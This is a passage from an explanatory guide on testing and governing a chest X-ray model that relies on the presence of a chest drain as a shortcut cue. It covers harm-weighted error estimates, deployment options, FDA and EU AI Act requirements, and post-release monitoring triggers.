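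In the emergency department, no patient has a drain yet. Every collapsed lung is therefore a conflict item, and every healthy lung is an agreement item. If 10 percent of the patients have a collapsed lung, q is 90 percent and the simple projection gives 92 percent accuracy. C's accuracy on the two kinds of patient who actually come in gives a lower figure:

0.9 × 0.967 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.90.

C still meets the hospital's minimum, although it misses 70 of every 100 collapsed lungs. A program that always answered "healthy" would also score 90 percent. Overall accuracy was the wrong requirement for this use, so the hospital needs a separate minimum accuracy for the patients who would suffer most from a mistake.

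### Weighting errors by harm

A team can include the harm in the projection by adding up, over all the cells,

(number of patients) × (error rate) × (harm per error).

Suppose doctors judge that missing an untreated collapse is 20 times as harmful as any other mistake, including missing a collapse they are already treating with a drain. The table applies these weights, 20 and 1, to mistakes on the 10,000 test images, assuming model A is 95 percent accurate in every cell.

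| Model | Missed collapses without a drain | Other errors | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, uses the intended feature | 15 | 485 | 500 | 785 |
| B, uses only the shortcut | 300 | 200 | 500 | 6,200 |
| C, mixed reliance | 210 | 290 | 500 | 4,490 |

The three models have the same accuracy, but C does nearly six times as much harm as A. Collapsed lungs without a drain make up 3 percent of the images but account for 94 percent of C's harm.

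Doctors may disagree about the weight of 20, but A does less harm than C at any weight above 1, so the disagreement does not affect the choice between them. If the choice does depend on the weight in another case, the team should report the weight at which its decision would change.

C also fails the example test plan, which requires a model to find at least 85 percent of collapsed lungs without a drain. C found 90 of 300, or 30 percent, and that shortfall is far too large for sampling error to explain.

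### The options

| Decision | When it makes sense | For model C |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The projection meets every limit, even at the low end of its margin | Not in the emergency department |
| Restrict | The cue holds in some settings, and the hospital can keep the model out of the others | Possibly for searching old X-rays |
| Retrain and repeat the tests | Developers can collect more conflict items or remove the cue | Add X-rays taken before doctors inserted a drain |
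| Add human review | Staff can pick out likely conflict cases without knowing the diagnosis | A radiologist promptly reads X-rays of patients with symptoms but no drain |
| Refuse | Nothing else meets the limits | If retraining and review both fall short |

A restriction works better if software enforces it, for example by rejecting X-rays from the emergency department. Staff can overlook a warning in a manual.

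Retraining produces a new model, so the team has to repeat the tests for every cue, including the tests the first model passed. The team also needs conflict items that the developers have not used to improve the model.

Human review is difficult because nobody knows which cases are conflict items until someone has diagnosed them. Among 1,000 emergency patients, C would answer "healthy" for about 940, of whom 70 have a collapsed lung. A radiologist could find those 70 by promptly reading all 940 X-rays, but then the model would hardly shorten the queue.

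Suppose instead that a rule based on symptoms, such as sudden chest pain, picks out 200 patients, including 80 of the 100 with a collapsed lung. If the patients C misses are as likely to have symptoms as the others, the rule picks out 56 of those 70. With the 30 that C finds, a radiologist who makes no mistakes would bring the total to 86 of 100, just above the limit. But small collapses may be both harder for C to see and less likely to cause symptoms, so the real total could be lower. The hospital should try the rule on past patients first. The radiologist should also read each X-ray before seeing C's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence the reading.

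### Whether a known shortcut is ever acceptable

Accepting some shortcuts may be reasonable. A shortcut carries information, so removing it can lower accuracy. Wu and Xiao point out that a highly predictive field may deserve substantial weight. A team can also measure and monitor a known shortcut. If the team rejects the model, the replacement may rely on a shortcut that nobody has found.

On the other hand, a link that held in the past may not continue. The errors also tend to recur in the same patients. If C misses an untreated collapse, it will probably miss it again on a second X-ray an hour later, so repeating the scan gives little protection. A doctor who sees the answer "healthy" can't tell whether it was based on the lung or on the missing drain.

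The shortcut can be acceptable for searching a closed archive. Suppose a researcher uses C to find old X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the hospital allows treatment information to be used for this. The images in the archive will not change, the researcher can measure how well drains match diagnoses there, and a missed image harms no patient. But the researcher should not use the results to train another diagnostic model, because they would contain too few untreated collapses and the new model could learn the same shortcut.

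The emergency department is the opposite case, because the link between drains and collapsed lungs no longer holds there from the first day. Even where a link is stable, a hospital may forbid the use of a cue, such as the patient's insurer, however well it predicts.

It therefore seems reasonable to accept a known shortcut if the rules allow it, the operator can check that the shortcut still predicts the correct answer, and mistakes on conflict items do little harm.

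### Passed tests, failed tests and tests that disagree

If swapping a cue changes a model's answers much more than a control edit does, the model relies on the cue. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the model does not rely on it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model relies on a cue, and uses a test that fails 60 percent of models that rely on the cue and 5 percent of models that don't. A fail would raise the tester's estimate to 92 percent, while a pass would lower it only to 30 percent.

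A passed test is also evidence only for the cues and range of values that the tester tried. A model that ignores wide chest drains may still respond to thin ones, or to a hospital mark that the tester never edited.

Tests can disagree because they measure different things, so a majority vote makes little sense. It is better to look for the reason.

| Results | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
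| Low accuracy on conflict items, but editing the cue changes no answers | The conflict items are harder, or the edit left part of the cue in place | Try the same edit on a model known to use the cue |
| Similar accuracy on both kinds of item, but editing the cue changes answers | Changes in opposite directions cancel out, or the model reacts to traces of the edit | Count the changes in each direction and compare them with a control edit |
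| High accuracy at a new hospital, but low accuracy on conflict items | The cue usually agrees with the diagnosis there too | Measure the agreement at that hospital |
| Masking the cue changes nothing, but an internal ablation does | Another part of the image carries the same information, or the ablation damaged something else | Mask both sources together and run a control ablation |

Low accuracy on conflict items counts against deployment whatever its cause. A patient with a missed collapse faces the same delay whether the model relied on the drain or could not detect a small collapse. The counterfactual and ablation results matter more for deciding what to repair. If the team can't explain why two results disagree, it should use the worse one in its projection.

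### What regulators ask for

#### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the agency's draft guidance for companies, describes shortcut learning. If every photograph of a melanoma includes a ruler, for example, a model may learn from the ruler and make "seemingly accurate (but misleading) predictions." The FDA adds that such errors are particularly hard to find when the validation data contain the same flaw.

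The draft makes several recommendations about data:

- Test data should generally come from sites that the developers did not use to build the model. At least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate.
- Companies should keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
- They should describe how the data vary in disease severity, patient demographics and scanning equipment, among other characteristics.
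- They should report a subgroup analysis for the characteristics they identify.

D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into three kinds. Stratified tests compare subgroups, shifted tests use data that differ from the training data in some specific way, and contrastive tests compare altered versions of the same input. In the data section of its draft, the FDA asks for subgroup results and for test data from other sites, which correspond to the first two kinds. It doesn't ask for a contrastive test or an ablation in that section or in the one on describing the model. The two sections therefore cover evidence of performance but leave companies to decide whether to provide evidence of what the model relies on.

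A subgroup analysis by scanner could still expose a scanner shortcut, especially if the company also splits the results by diagnosis. The FDA intends to choose specific tests based on a device's risk, so it could ask for more testing of a particular device.

The FDA's draft guidance is not binding, and companies can use another approach that satisfies the law. On October 1, 2026, the agency made finalizing the guidance a top priority for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

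Under the final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a company that wants to retrain a model already on the market can describe the planned changes in advance and then make them without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan can still require an application.

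#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Article 10 sets out the data duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes providers' obligation to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

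Neither article requires a counterfactual test or an ablation. A company that found a scanner shortcut likely to harm patients might have to correct it as a bias under Article 10, so evidence of reliance could help the company comply. But the Act does not explicitly require that evidence, and a company could try to meet both duties with data checks and performance results alone. Technical standards could set more specific tests, but they are late, and the EU gave that delay as one reason for amending the Act.

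The start dates have moved. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the current ones:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into products that already have EU safety rules | August 2, 2028 |

The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date would probably apply to the collapsed-lung model. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's duties for certain products if the safety rules for those products give equal protection.

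Subgroup analysis may require sensitive information, such as patients' ethnicity. Under the amendment, deployers, such as hospitals, also have a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. This basis applies only in exceptional cases, where using the data is strictly necessary, and under strict safeguards.

### Monitoring after release

A hospital can start monitoring a model before anyone acts on its answers. In a shadow deployment, the model runs on real patients' data while doctors work as usual. An August 2026 FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI lists this among several ways to confirm performance, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA paper is not guidance. Shadow deployment also suits other kinds of models, and a hospital could use it to check the projection against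 real results before patients depend on the model.

#### Tracking cue agreement

After release, the hospital should keep measuring how often the cue agrees with the diagnosis. Suppose C runs on a ward where the drain matches the diagnosis in 92 percent of patients. Each month, staff check 400 patients chosen at random, and the hospital suspends the model if the drain matches in 353 or fewer, which is just below the cautious break-even share of 88.3 percent. If agreement stays at 92 percent, the chance of a false alarm in any month is less than 1 percent. If agreement falls to 86 percent, the first monthly check after the fall has about a 90 percent chance of leading to suspension.

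Confirmed diagnoses can take time, so staff can also watch how many X-rays show a drain. A sudden change would be an early warning, but a steady number proves little, because fewer of the patients with drains could have a collapsed lung.

#### Auditing conflict cases

Agreement can stay high while the model gets worse on the remaining conflict cases, so the hospital needs to check those separately. It can find untreated collapses in later records, as it did for the test set, and look up the model's output for each one. Checking only the X-rays that C labeled "collapsed" would find false alarms but none of the missed cases.

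Suppose the hospital approved a retrained model that finds 90 percent of these collapses, and the hospital audits 100 collapses every quarter. If it suspends the model whenever the model finds fewer than 80, a model that still finds 90 percent will almost never trigger the rule. One that has dropped to 70 percent will trigger it about 98 percent of the time. But a model that has dropped to 80 percent, which is already below the plan's limit, has a more than even chance of failing to trigger it in any one quarter. The auditors should therefore also pool the results of several quarters.

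An audit of the model can be biased if the people doing the readings have seen its answers. If a radiologist sees the model's answer "healthy" before making a diagnosis, the diagnosis may match because the answer influenced it, so some of the readings should come from people who have not seen the model's answer.

#### Setting a trigger for withdrawal

The hospital should write down its triggers before release, for the same reason it sets the test limits in advance. Along with the two counts above, the triggers could include serious harm to a single patient, which would lead to an immediate review.

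Some changes should trigger new tests even if no count has changed yet. These include a new scanner, a new rule for when doctors insert drains, using the model in another department, and an update from the vendor. A product built on another company's general-purpose model can also change when that company updates its model. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may need to monitor both the product and the underlying model.

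Finally, the plan should name someone with the authority to switch the model off and describe how the department will sort X-rays without it. Otherwise, staff may keep using a model that has reached its trigger because they have nothing to replace it with.
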